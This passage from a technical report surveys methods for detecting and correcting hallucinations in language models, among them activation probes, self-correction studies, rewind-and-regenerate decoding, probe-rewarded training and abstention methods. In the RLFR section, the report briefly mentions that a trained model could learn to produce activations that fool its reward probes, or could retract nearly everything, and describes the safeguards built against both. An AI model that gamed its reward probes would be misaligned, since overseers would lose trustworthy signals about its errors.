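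Training the probes required long texts with the errors marked. The researchers used LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual detail, and added LongFact++, a set about ten times as large that covers narrow topics, biographies, research with references and landmark court cases. Language models answered the prompts, and Claude searched the web to label the entities in each answer. Claude was told to check whether an entity was correct in its sentence, not just whether it existed, so "Oxford" should count as an error where it is the wrong university, even though it is real. The probes for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, were trained on about 25,000 answers written by five models, including some answers to short trivia questions.

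The labels apply to whole phrases, but often only one token in a phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake may lie entirely in the final "02". Training therefore minimizes a loss, or penalty, with two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p when the label y is 1 (false) and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. The first part scores each token i separately, with a weight cᵢ of 10 inside a labeled phrase and 1 elsewhere so that ordinary tokens don't dominate. The second part, the span-max loss, scores each phrase s only by its highest token score.

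Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the year is wrong. The first part of the loss adds a large penalty for the low scores on "born" and "in", about 2.3 each before weighting, although those words are fine. The span-max part uses only the highest score, 0.9, and adds about 0.1. If the phrase were correct, the same score would add 2.3, so the probe has to give every token in a correct phrase a low score. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

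#### Changing the model to make errors easier to detect

In a second version, training also adjusts low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. This improves detection but changes what the model writes. When Obeso and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B without any constraint, GPT-4.1 rated the altered model's answers better than the original's in only 35.9% of comparisons. The altered model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%.

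Penalizing changes to the model's original token probabilities remedied this. With a suitable penalty, the altered model won 52.8% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU, while the probe's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. Most of the published detection results come from adapters trained with a weaker constraint, under which the 8B model won 34.4% of comparisons. A developer could probably use the stronger penalty to get nearly the same detection performance without degrading the model.

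### How well the probes detect errors

These are the AUC scores for Llama-3.3-70B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Signal | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

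LongFact and HealthBench call for long answers. HealthBench's medical questions were not used in training, so the probe's score of 0.91 there shows that it had not simply learned the topics of its training prompts. On LongFact, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the probe with adapters detected 72% of false entities, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%.

Uncertainty works better on TriviaQA, whose questions each have one short answer. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy scored 0.94, above the linear probe (0.92) but below the probe with adapters (0.97). The trivia test is also easier than everyday use because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, which removed the borderline cases.

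The result on MATH is more surprising because the probes were trained only on factual text. A solution has no names or dates to check, so the researchers tested whether the highest score of any token predicted a wrong final answer. Some pattern in the activations apparently accompanies both factual and mathematical errors. But on the 8B model, the linear probe did no better than semantic entropy, with an AUC of about 0.85 for each. On the 70B model, adapters raised the AUC but didn't catch more errors at the 10% threshold.

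Asking a model whether it has hallucinated works less well than using a probe. When the researchers asked the two Llama models whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences from long texts. Training the models to answer this question helped very little.

Training on long texts also matters. Probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts, however many trivia examples they had. Probes trained on long texts scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia answers than probes trained on trivia. However, long texts cost much more to label.

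#### Transfer between models

A probe can also check text that another model wrote, if the probe's own model processes that text. Obeso and colleagues tested probes with adapters on all pairs of five models. The AUC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when each probe checked its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did worse on text by larger models, perhaps because that text contains true facts the smaller model never learned.

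The researchers conclude that the probes mostly use features of factuality that different models share. The transfer at least rules out a signal that exists only in the writing model while it writes. But models trained on similar text probably lack many of the same facts and may share misconceptions, so a probe on a second model is not necessarily an independent check.

### False alarms when errors are rare

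Probes, like other verifiers, become less precise as errors become rarer. On long texts, the best of these probes have a recall of about 70% at a false positive rate of 10%. If 20 of 100 entities are false, such a probe catches 14 and wrongly flags 8 true ones. If only 5 are false, it catches about 3.5 and wrongly flags about 9.5, so the share of correct flags falls from 64% to 27%.

The AUC does not reflect this change because it does not depend on how common errors are. At the lower error rate, half the flags would be correct only if the probe kept the same recall and its false positive rate fell from 10% to 3.7%.

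False alarms add up over a long answer. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B contained about 64 checkable entities on average. If 5% of those were false, a probe with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would catch about two errors per answer and raise about six false alarms. Deleting every flagged detail would then remove about three true details for each false one.

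### Does a probe detect falsehood or missing knowledge?

A probe's only input is the model's activations, so it can detect an error only if the model processes false statements differently from true ones. If the training text had repeatedly included the false claim that Curie taught at Oxford, the model would presumably produce that claim in the same way as her real birthplace, and its activations might contain no sign of the error.

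In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They then sorted the errors by how strongly each depended on the person named. To measure this dependence, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model writes its answer, and recorded how far the answer probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated", meaning that the model had drawn on something it had learned about that person. They classed the remaining errors, which were closer to guesses, as "unassociated".

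Their introductory example of an associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often occur together. The detectors had much more trouble with errors of this kind, as the AUC scores for Llama-3-8B show:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
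| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and carry little information about whether the result is true. Their other measurements are consistent with this. Activations for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

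By this account, "Curie taught at Oxford" should be a fairly easy error to detect if the model wrote "Oxford" because that word often follows "taught at" in biographies of scientists. "Curie was born in Paris" should be harder to detect because Paris is closely connected with her. Both sentences state a false relation between real entities, so the difference in difficulty does not depend on whether the names exist.

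Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors about the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. A probe may therefore be least reliable on the subjects that users ask about most.

The experiment does not show whether the same pattern holds in long texts, because it used short sentences of fixed form and simple probes, each trained on 2,000 examples. A strong association also differs somewhat from a false fact the model has firmly learned, and the probes still detected the associated errors at 0.69, well above chance. The results nevertheless suggest caution about the AUC of 0.90 on LongFact. Its prompts ask for many specific details, so a large share of the errors may be guesses, which are easier to detect.

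#### When the model has learned the right answer

Some confident errors are easier for probes to detect because the model contains the correct information. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the surrounding prompt until it answered wrongly. Depending on the model and setting, 9% to 43% of cases were high-certainty errors on questions the model had shown it could answer correctly. A probe trained on such cases reduced these errors by 1 to 5 percentage points more than general methods did.

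Several other studies report the same gap between what a model has learned and what it writes. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer from the last layer in 74% of the cases where the model had written a wrong one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on choices between two candidates. In 61% of one Claude configuration's wrong choices, the model had correctly answered both underlying factual questions when asked them separately.

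Other errors occur because the model has learned something false, and their share seems to vary widely. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) attributes between none and 48% of errors to wrong knowledge, depending on the test. Better probes may not help with those errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that a model's internal states often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, and cites as evidence the failure of many truthfulness probes on new kinds of data.

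#### Real entities in a false relation

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors have no single false entity to flag. Their labels partly cover such cases, because Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, but the person may have been elected in a different year or not at all. The labeled phrases had a median length of five tokens, and one in ten was longer than about 13.

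The probes performed about equally well on dates, people, organizations and other types of entity. But the researchers did not score false relations separately, so the probes could be worse at detecting those than the overall AUC indicates.

### Detectors from late 2025 and 2026

Some detectors replace the linear formula with a small neural network, which can separate the activations of true and false statements along a curved boundary. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained both kinds on Qwen2.5-7B. On LongFact, switching from the linear formula to the neural network raised the AUC from 0.902 to 0.953, but raised recall at a 10% false positive rate only from 68.9% to 70.2%.

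There are also reasons to doubt Liang and Wang's figures. The accuracy they report for each probe matches its AUC to four decimal places, although the two measure different things. Entropy, one of their baselines, scores 0.31 on TriviaQA, which is far worse than guessing. Obeso and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.838 for a linear probe on the same model and type of text, so the two papers probably score their probes differently. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found almost no benefit from more complex probes, which never differed from simpler ones by more than 0.01 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

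Prasad and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, built a system that trains a model to correct its own errors and uses two probes to detect them. The first probe finds where each entity begins and ends. The second combines activations from across the entity and estimates whether it is false. The second probe reached an AUC of 0.94 when given entity boundaries marked by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In use, the second probe had to rely on the boundaries found by the first, and on activations from a model whose weights had changed in training. Under these conditions, 85% of its flags were right, but it caught only 56% of the errors. The 85% figure depends on how many errors the text contained. If a quarter of the entities were false, the probe's false positive rate would be about 3.3%, and on text with 5% false entities, only about 47% of its flags would be right. That is still much better than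 27%, but the probe would miss nearly half the errors.

These probes may not have overcome the problem that Cheang and colleagues found. Liang and Wang, and Prasad and colleagues, each report a single score for all the false entities in a test, so the gains could come mainly from guesses, which were already easier to detect.

Other detectors classify a whole answer at once. *TriLens* (2026) tracks the uncertainty of next-token predictions across the model's layers, and its AUC was on average 12.1 points out of 100 higher than that of an earlier probe. Scores for whole answers are not comparable with scores for single tokens. Correcting text while the model writes it requires locating the error, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score lower on this task than on judging whole answers.

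*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, a separate small model that reads the finished text and scores every token. It does not use the writing model's activations, so it also works with models whose internals are not public. It was trained on mathematical solutions in which four other models had marked the errors. On solutions containing errors, the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a token-level F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 63.6 out of 100. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than 50 times as large, scored 55.1. But in error-free solutions, the small detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B.

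A probe's very high score can depend on the kind of error in the test. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a linear probe reached an AUC above 0.98 at detecting errors that researchers had planted in a model's reasoning. Unlike the model's own mistakes, a planted error may conflict with what the model would have written. The probe could not predict which planted errors would reach the final answer.

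DESCAPE, a system by Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, uses a signal closer to the recall that Cheang and colleagues studied. The researchers switched off part of the processing in a block of layers, such as layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how far the log-probability of each token fell:

δ(v) = log p_full(v) − log p_off(v)

The fall, δ, was large for names and numbers and close to zero for words such as "the". Extremely large falls were more frequent at false tokens but also occurred at true ones, so a large δ does not by itself identify an error. A small probe learns to estimate δ without switching anything off. DESCAPE then makes candidate tokens with extreme values less likely and those in a middle range more likely, before the model writes any of them. The benefit varied greatly between models. On biographies, the FActScore of Llama-3.1-8B rose from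 47.1% to 67.2%, but Mistral-7B gained only 0.9 points and Qwen2.5-7B 0.1.

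## What the system does with a flagged claim

Suppose a verifier flags "taught at Oxford" in the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford." The system can respond in five ways, each requiring different information.

| Action | What the reader sees | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "… and taught in Paris." | the place of the error and the right answer |
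| Retract | "… won two Nobel Prizes. I'm not certain where she taught." | the place of the error |
| Warn | the original sentence, marked "not sure" | the sentence that contains the error |
| Abstain | "I don't know." | a sign that the answer probably contains an error |
| Rewind and regenerate | whatever the model writes on another attempt | a point before the error, and a way to tell whether the new text is better |

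Abstaining needs the least information, but it discards the correct details (Warsaw, 1867 and the prizes) along with the false one (Oxford). A warning keeps the whole text, including the false statement. Some systems use several of these actions in turn. EVER, for example, corrects or rewrites a sentence first and warns or abstains only if doubt remains.

False alarms also do different amounts of harm. If the sentence had correctly said "taught in Paris", a mistaken warning would make the reader doubt a true statement, but a mistaken correction could replace it with a false one. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out how precise a verifier must be before it is worth replacing what it flags. Let π be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, R the share of those wrong answers that a second attempt repairs, and D the share of wrongly flagged answers that a second attempt spoils.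 With N flags, the number of right answers changes by

N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

This is positive only if π exceeds D/(R + D). For example, if second attempts repair half of the wrong answers and spoil a tenth of the right ones, the system gains as long as more than 17% of its flags are correct. If they repair a tenth and spoil half, more than 83% must be correct.

Hegde measured these rates on grade-school math problems with Llama-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023. The detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, and 87.6% of the flagged answers were wrong. Second attempts corrected 58 of the wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones, for a net gain of eight. At those rates, the break-even precision is 85.9%, slightly below the detector's 87.6%. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of flags would have gained 66 answers, or 5 percentage points.

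Few repairs succeeded because about two thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation. In those solutions, the model had chosen the wrong plan and carried it out correctly, which left no single step to fix. Stronger models probably repair more false claims and spoil fewer true ones, but the formula applies to them too. When 5% of the entities in a text are false, about 27% of a good probe's flags are correct. To fix more errors than it introduces, a system that replaces everything such a probe flags must repair false claims at nearly three times the rate at which it spoils true ones.

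### Can a model correct its own mistakes?

The cheapest way to correct an answer is to have the model that wrote it revise it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three prompts, which asked the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The table gives the percentage of right answers on grade-school math problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

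| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With an answer key to stop the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column shows why earlier studies reported gains. Their software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped once the answer was right, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer. On a multiple-choice question, continuing also reveals to the model that its last choice was wrong. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

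Huang and colleagues suspect that the request for a review itself makes the model less likely to give a good answer. The wording of the request mattered for Llama 2. Its math score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one review when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. The math score of GPT-4 Turbo, the newest model in the study, changed less, from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0% after two reviews, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's largest drop amounts to three answers on the 200-question test.

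Another experiment compared reviewing answers with answering again. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each math problem for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the instructions for the review were more complete than those for the draft. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

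Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and similarly found no reliable evidence that prompting a model for feedback on its own work improves its answers in general. Self-correction did work on tasks whose answers split into parts that are easier to check separately, such as the lists of names in the Chain-of-Verification experiments. It also worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, for example from running its code, or after large-scale training in self-correction.

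The survey cautions that systems such as RARR search the web only to correct a draft, although the same search could have improved the draft itself. An improvement over a draft written without search therefore does not show that correcting a draft works better than searching before writing it. The results for EVER support this, since retrieval before writing worked about as well as checking with search during writing.

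#### Finding the error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) replied in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that self-correction requires both finding a mistake and fixing it, and that models lacked only the first ability. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one solution, the model had to put four words in alphabetical order and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the first mistake, or recognized that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

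Models raised more false alarms on solutions without mistakes when they judged each step separately than when they judged the whole solution at once. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because each judgment is another chance to report an error that isn't there.

They then gave the model the true location of the mistake and had it correct the solution from there. Accuracy rose on all five types of task, with little effect on answers that were already right. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings, because the location of a mistake also reveals that there is one, much as an answer key does. Both experiments suggest that models could often do better on another attempt but could not identify when one was needed. A small classifier trained on other tasks was better at finding mistakes than a prompted large model, which favors using a separate verifier.

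Tests on newer models have had mixed results. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open models and let them continue. The models, including those without special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors within the same answer. However, a planted error may be easier for a model to notice than one it was inclined to make. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to find the first mistake in a student's solution even when given the correct solution.

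The 2026 experiments described earlier fit the view that an outside signal matters. Chain-of-Verification without search made two small models worse, while Elimelech and colleagues' equation checker improved three. The leading models of late 2026 are larger or newer than any in these tests and may correct themselves more reliably.

### Rewinding and writing again

If a model can improve an answer when given the location of the error, a probe might supply that location while the model is writing. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system on this idea in *DSVD*. The system uses no outside source, so any improvement has to come from what the model has already learned.

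The system relies on errors being easier to detect after the model has written them. In a preliminary test on science questions, a probe given only the question predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.65, and one also given the answer reached 0.87. Even within an answer, the signal tends to arrive a few tokens late. For example, "located in New" could continue with "York" or "Zealand", so a detector has little to evaluate until the next word.

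To train their detector, Guo and colleagues had to find the exact point where each wrong answer went wrong. They cut the answer off before each token i and calculated how likely the model was to continue with the correct answer instead:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ log p(gⱼ | x₀ … xᵢ₋₁, g₀ … gⱼ₋₁)

Here x₀, x₁, … are the tokens of the wrong answer, and g₀, g₁, … are those of the correct one. P is highest at the position where the correct answer would have fitted best but the model wrote something else. In "Curie taught at Oxford", that position is probably just after "taught at", so "Oxford" gets the label "false".

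While the model writes, small probes on all its layers score each token. If any of the last ten tokens scores above 0.5, the software deletes all ten and generates five possible continuations of 20 tokens each. It keeps the one with the highest value of

f = Σᵢ [log p(xᵢ) − 0.1 × log zᵢ]

where p is the model's probability for the token and z is the detector's probability that the token is false. Suppose two continuations differ only in one word. If "Oxford" has p = 0.5 and z = 0.9, it contributes −0.68. If "Paris" has p = 0.4 and z = 0.05, it contributes −0.62 and wins. But if the model gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.3, the contribution is −0.90 and "Oxford" returns. With this weighting, the detector can decide between close alternatives but seldom rescues an answer that the model considers much less likely.

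The table shows results on biographies and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing to answer.

| Model | TruthfulQA, ordinary writing | TruthfulQA, DSVD | FActScore, ordinary writing | FActScore, DSVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
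| Llama 2 7B | 31.9 | 48.4 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.7 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.4 | 28.9 | 25.6 | 28.1 |

Llama 2, the oldest model, had by far the largest gain, at 16.5 points. The newer models gained 2.6 and 0.5 points on the same questions. In biographies, the gains were between 0.7 and 2.5 points, and most of the unsupported claims remained.

One likely reason is that biographies require many specific facts. If the model never learned where a minor footballer was born, all five continuations will be guesses. With a misconception, the model may have learned both the popular answer and the true one. The detector's training may also have limited its performance. Guo and colleagues trained it on short answers to simple questions, and Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers do noticeably worse on long texts.

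When Guo and colleagues ranked the continuations without using the detector, Llama 2's TruthfulQA score fell only from 48.4 to 47.6, so most of that gain came from rewinding at the right moments. When they replaced the detector with a measure of how close the two most probable tokens were, the score fell to 29.2, below that of the unaided model, so rewinding at poorly chosen points did harm. On Qwen's biographies, the ranking accounted for about half of the improvement.

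#### The same idea in image description

Models that describe images can hallucinate objects, such as a fork on a table that has none. Rewinding is more likely to work for these models because the image is still available as evidence on the second attempt.

*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes REVERSE, a system that trains the model to flag its own phrases. The training data contain 1.3 million examples in which one special marker follows each correct phrase and another follows each invented one. The model learns to place the markers, but the training excludes the invented words so that it does not learn to write them. In use, when the probability of the marker for an invented phrase exceeds a threshold, often as low as 0.3%, the software returns to the last phrase that passed and samples a replacement with more randomness. It can also add a hint to the prompt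 that names the doubtful phrase.

After ten failed attempts, REVERSE goes back to the start of the sentence, in case the cause lies further back. After 50, it stops and returns the text with a notice that it detected a hallucination but could not correct it. On one set of images, 7.8% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were not there. REVERSE lowered that share to 6.0% without reducing the number of real objects mentioned. A stricter threshold lowered it to 4.0%, but the model then mentioned only 26.9% of the real objects, down from 51.0%.

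*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method, verifier-guided decoding. When the model names an object, a linear probe uses the model's attention to the image and to other parts of its input to estimate the risk that the object is absent from the image. If the risk is high, the software rewinds to just before the object's name, forbids that word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. For LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the share of absent objects from 7.8% to 4.4%, while coverage of real objects stayed almost the same, at 50.8%. For Qwen2-VL, the share of absent objects fell from 7.4% to 1.9%, but coverage also fell, from 68.4% to 55.6%.

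Forbidding a word suits image descriptions because a description without the fork is still correct. It would work less well on the Curie sentence, because if the software forbade "Oxford" after "taught at", the model might write "Cambridge" instead.

### Training a model to correct or retract

Prasad and colleagues train the model itself to decide what to do with each flag, using a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a score for each and gradually learns to produce responses that score well.

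When the detection probes flag an entity in an answer, the software uses a separate prompt to have the model maintain, retract or correct the claim. If the answer said that Curie "taught at Oxford", the model could keep Oxford, say that it isn't certain where she taught, or replace Oxford with Paris. The first option lets the model keep a claim that the probes flagged by mistake. The model then writes the text that carries out its choice.

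Each of these responses needs a score during training, and checking them all with web searches would be expensive. Prasad and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade a collection of examples and trained two more probes to predict its grades. One estimates whether a retraction identifies the error and admits the uncertainty. The other estimates whether a correction states what was wrong and gives a true replacement. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings for clarity and staying on topic, so a response has to do well on all three to earn a high reward.

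The reward probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. If they used activations from the model being trained, that model might learn to produce activations that score well without writing better corrections. The training also aims for about 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. Retractions are easier because they need no new fact, so without this target the model might have retracted nearly everything.

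After training, the model can write 32 responses to each flag. The software takes the most common choice of action and then the response with the highest reward. In a test with 256 responses from the untrained model, using the probes for this selection resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the errors than asking the model to rate each response from 1 to 10. The activations evidently contain information about errors that the model does not use when asked for a rating, which may help explain why self-correction by prompting so often fails.

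#### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model, Gemma-3-12B. Out of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Training made the model less likely to write false claims | 10 | 90 |
| Corrections and retractions left in the text improved what followed | 35 | 55 |
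| The corrections and retractions resolved errors themselves | 13 | 42 |

The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable entities on average, compared with 63.6 for the original, so the 10 points from training do not come from saying less. The largest part, 35 points, depends on putting each correction into the answer before the model writes the rest. When the researchers stored the corrections separately, the total reduction was only 31%. The untrained original model achieved about the same reduction when the system flagged the model's errors and inserted its own responses.

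This is stronger evidence that intervening early improves the rest of an answer than the sentence-checking experiments provide, but it does not show why. Replacing "Oxford" could prevent a later sentence about leaving Oxford, but several retractions already in the text could also make the model write more cautiously in general. Prasad and colleagues favor the second explanation, and the average number of entities did fall by 7%, to 59.1. That drop is too small to account for the whole effect unless the model mainly left out its least reliable claims.

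The repairs were less successful. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, for example by maintaining the false claim or replacing it with another. Out of 100 hallucinations, the system therefore missed 44, mishandled about 24, retracted 20 and corrected 12. The model retracted more claims than it corrected, as one would expect if many of the errors were guesses about facts it had never learned.

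Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the final answers with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the training data, so any systematic mistakes in its judgments would affect both the data and the grades. The researchers also checked samples by hand. They report that, in rare cases, the rest of an answer broke down into poor text after repeated or severe interventions.

### Declining to answer

A system that cannot correct an error can still withhold the answer. Obeso and colleagues tested the simplest version of this, selective answering, on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. The software stops the model as soon as any token's probe score passes a threshold and returns "I don't know".

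Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Lowering the probe's threshold made the model attempt fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. However, Obeso and colleagues report that reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for everyday use. Out of 1,000 questions, correct answers would fall from at most about 240 to around 120.

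Stopping at the first flag would be worse still in a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 64 entities, all correct, and the probe has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of having none is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. For long texts, a system has to retract or mark individual claims instead.

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFY, a method that trains a model to check its answer before giving it to the user. Asked where Marie Curie taught, the model might first write "Oxford". It then writes a related question, such as which university made Curie a professor, and answers "Paris". Next it answers the original question again with that exchange in its context. If the new answer agrees with the first, the model gives it to the user, and if not, it abstains. If the new answer here were "Paris", the model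 would abstain even though Paris is correct, because the method treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty and does not try to choose the better answer.

Altinisik and colleagues take their training examples from the model's own attempts at trivia questions. A larger model writes the checking questions and judges whether the answers agree. They keep only examples in which a correct first answer passes the check or a wrong one fails it. Training on wrong answers could teach the model those errors, so they leave these answers in the text the model receives but exclude them from the text it learns to produce.

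The table compares VeriFY with two other ways of teaching or prompting a model to abstain. In refusal training, the model learns to decline questions it previously got wrong. In the sampling method, the model answers each question several times and declines if the answers disagree. The figures are percentages of TriviaQA questions.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
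| Gemma 2 9B, unchanged | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| Sampling | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| Refusal training | 70.2 | 9.5 | 20.3 |
| Sampling | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 |
| VeriFY | 75.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

On Gemma, VeriFY cut wrong answers by more than half and right answers by only 2.3 points. It did only slightly better than sampling. On Llama, sampling removed far more wrong answers than VeriFY but also far more right ones, so the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

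VeriFY gave up a smaller share of correct answers than selective answering, which gave up half. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models tested with VeriFY already answered most of the TriviaQA questions correctly, whereas Llama-3.3-70B got most of its SimpleQA attempts wrong. VeriFY also lost more correct answers on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, it raised the share of Gemma's attempted answers that were right from 44.2% to 54.3%, but the model gave up roughly 18% of the answers it would otherwise have got right.

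The training examples have to reflect what the model being trained has learned. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on examples generated by Qwen2.5 7B, it declined only 1.5% of the questions and still made nearly all its errors. Even a model trained on its own examples will miss errors that it makes consistently, and semantic entropy misses them too.

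## How much these systems reduce false statements

Published results for verify-and-correct systems range from a few percent fewer errors to more than 90% fewer, and one well-known method made newer small models worse. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because researchers use different models, tasks, graders and definitions of an error. Arithmetic can correct for some of these differences, but not for differences in how the graders work.

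### From points to relative reductions

When EVER checked GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies from memory, Kang and colleagues measured a rise in factual precision from 71.8% to 75.2%. Unsupported claims fell from 28.2% to 24.8% of the total, which is 12% fewer. When the model wrote from retrieved documents and EVER then checked it with search, precision rose from 92.7% to 95.8%. That is a slightly smaller gain in points, but unsupported claims fell from 7.3% to 4.2%, or 42% fewer. If precision rises from p to q, the relative reduction is

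(q − p) / (1 − p)

The relative reduction is closer to what a reader notices, but it is unstable when the error rate is low. A grading mistake of one percentage point shifts it by about 14 points when 7.3% of claims are unsupported, but by less than 4 when 28.2% are.

The measured reduction also depends on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of attempted questions or of all questions. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B abandon an answer whenever a probe's score passed 0.5. The share of attempted questions that the model got wrong fell from 72.1% to 49.6%, a reduction of 31%. But the model attempted only 19.1% of the questions, down from 76.1%, so wrong answers fell from 54.9% to 9.5% of all questions, a reduction of 83%. Right answers also fell, from 21.2% to 9.6% of all questions, and neither the 31% nor the 83% figure reflects that loss.

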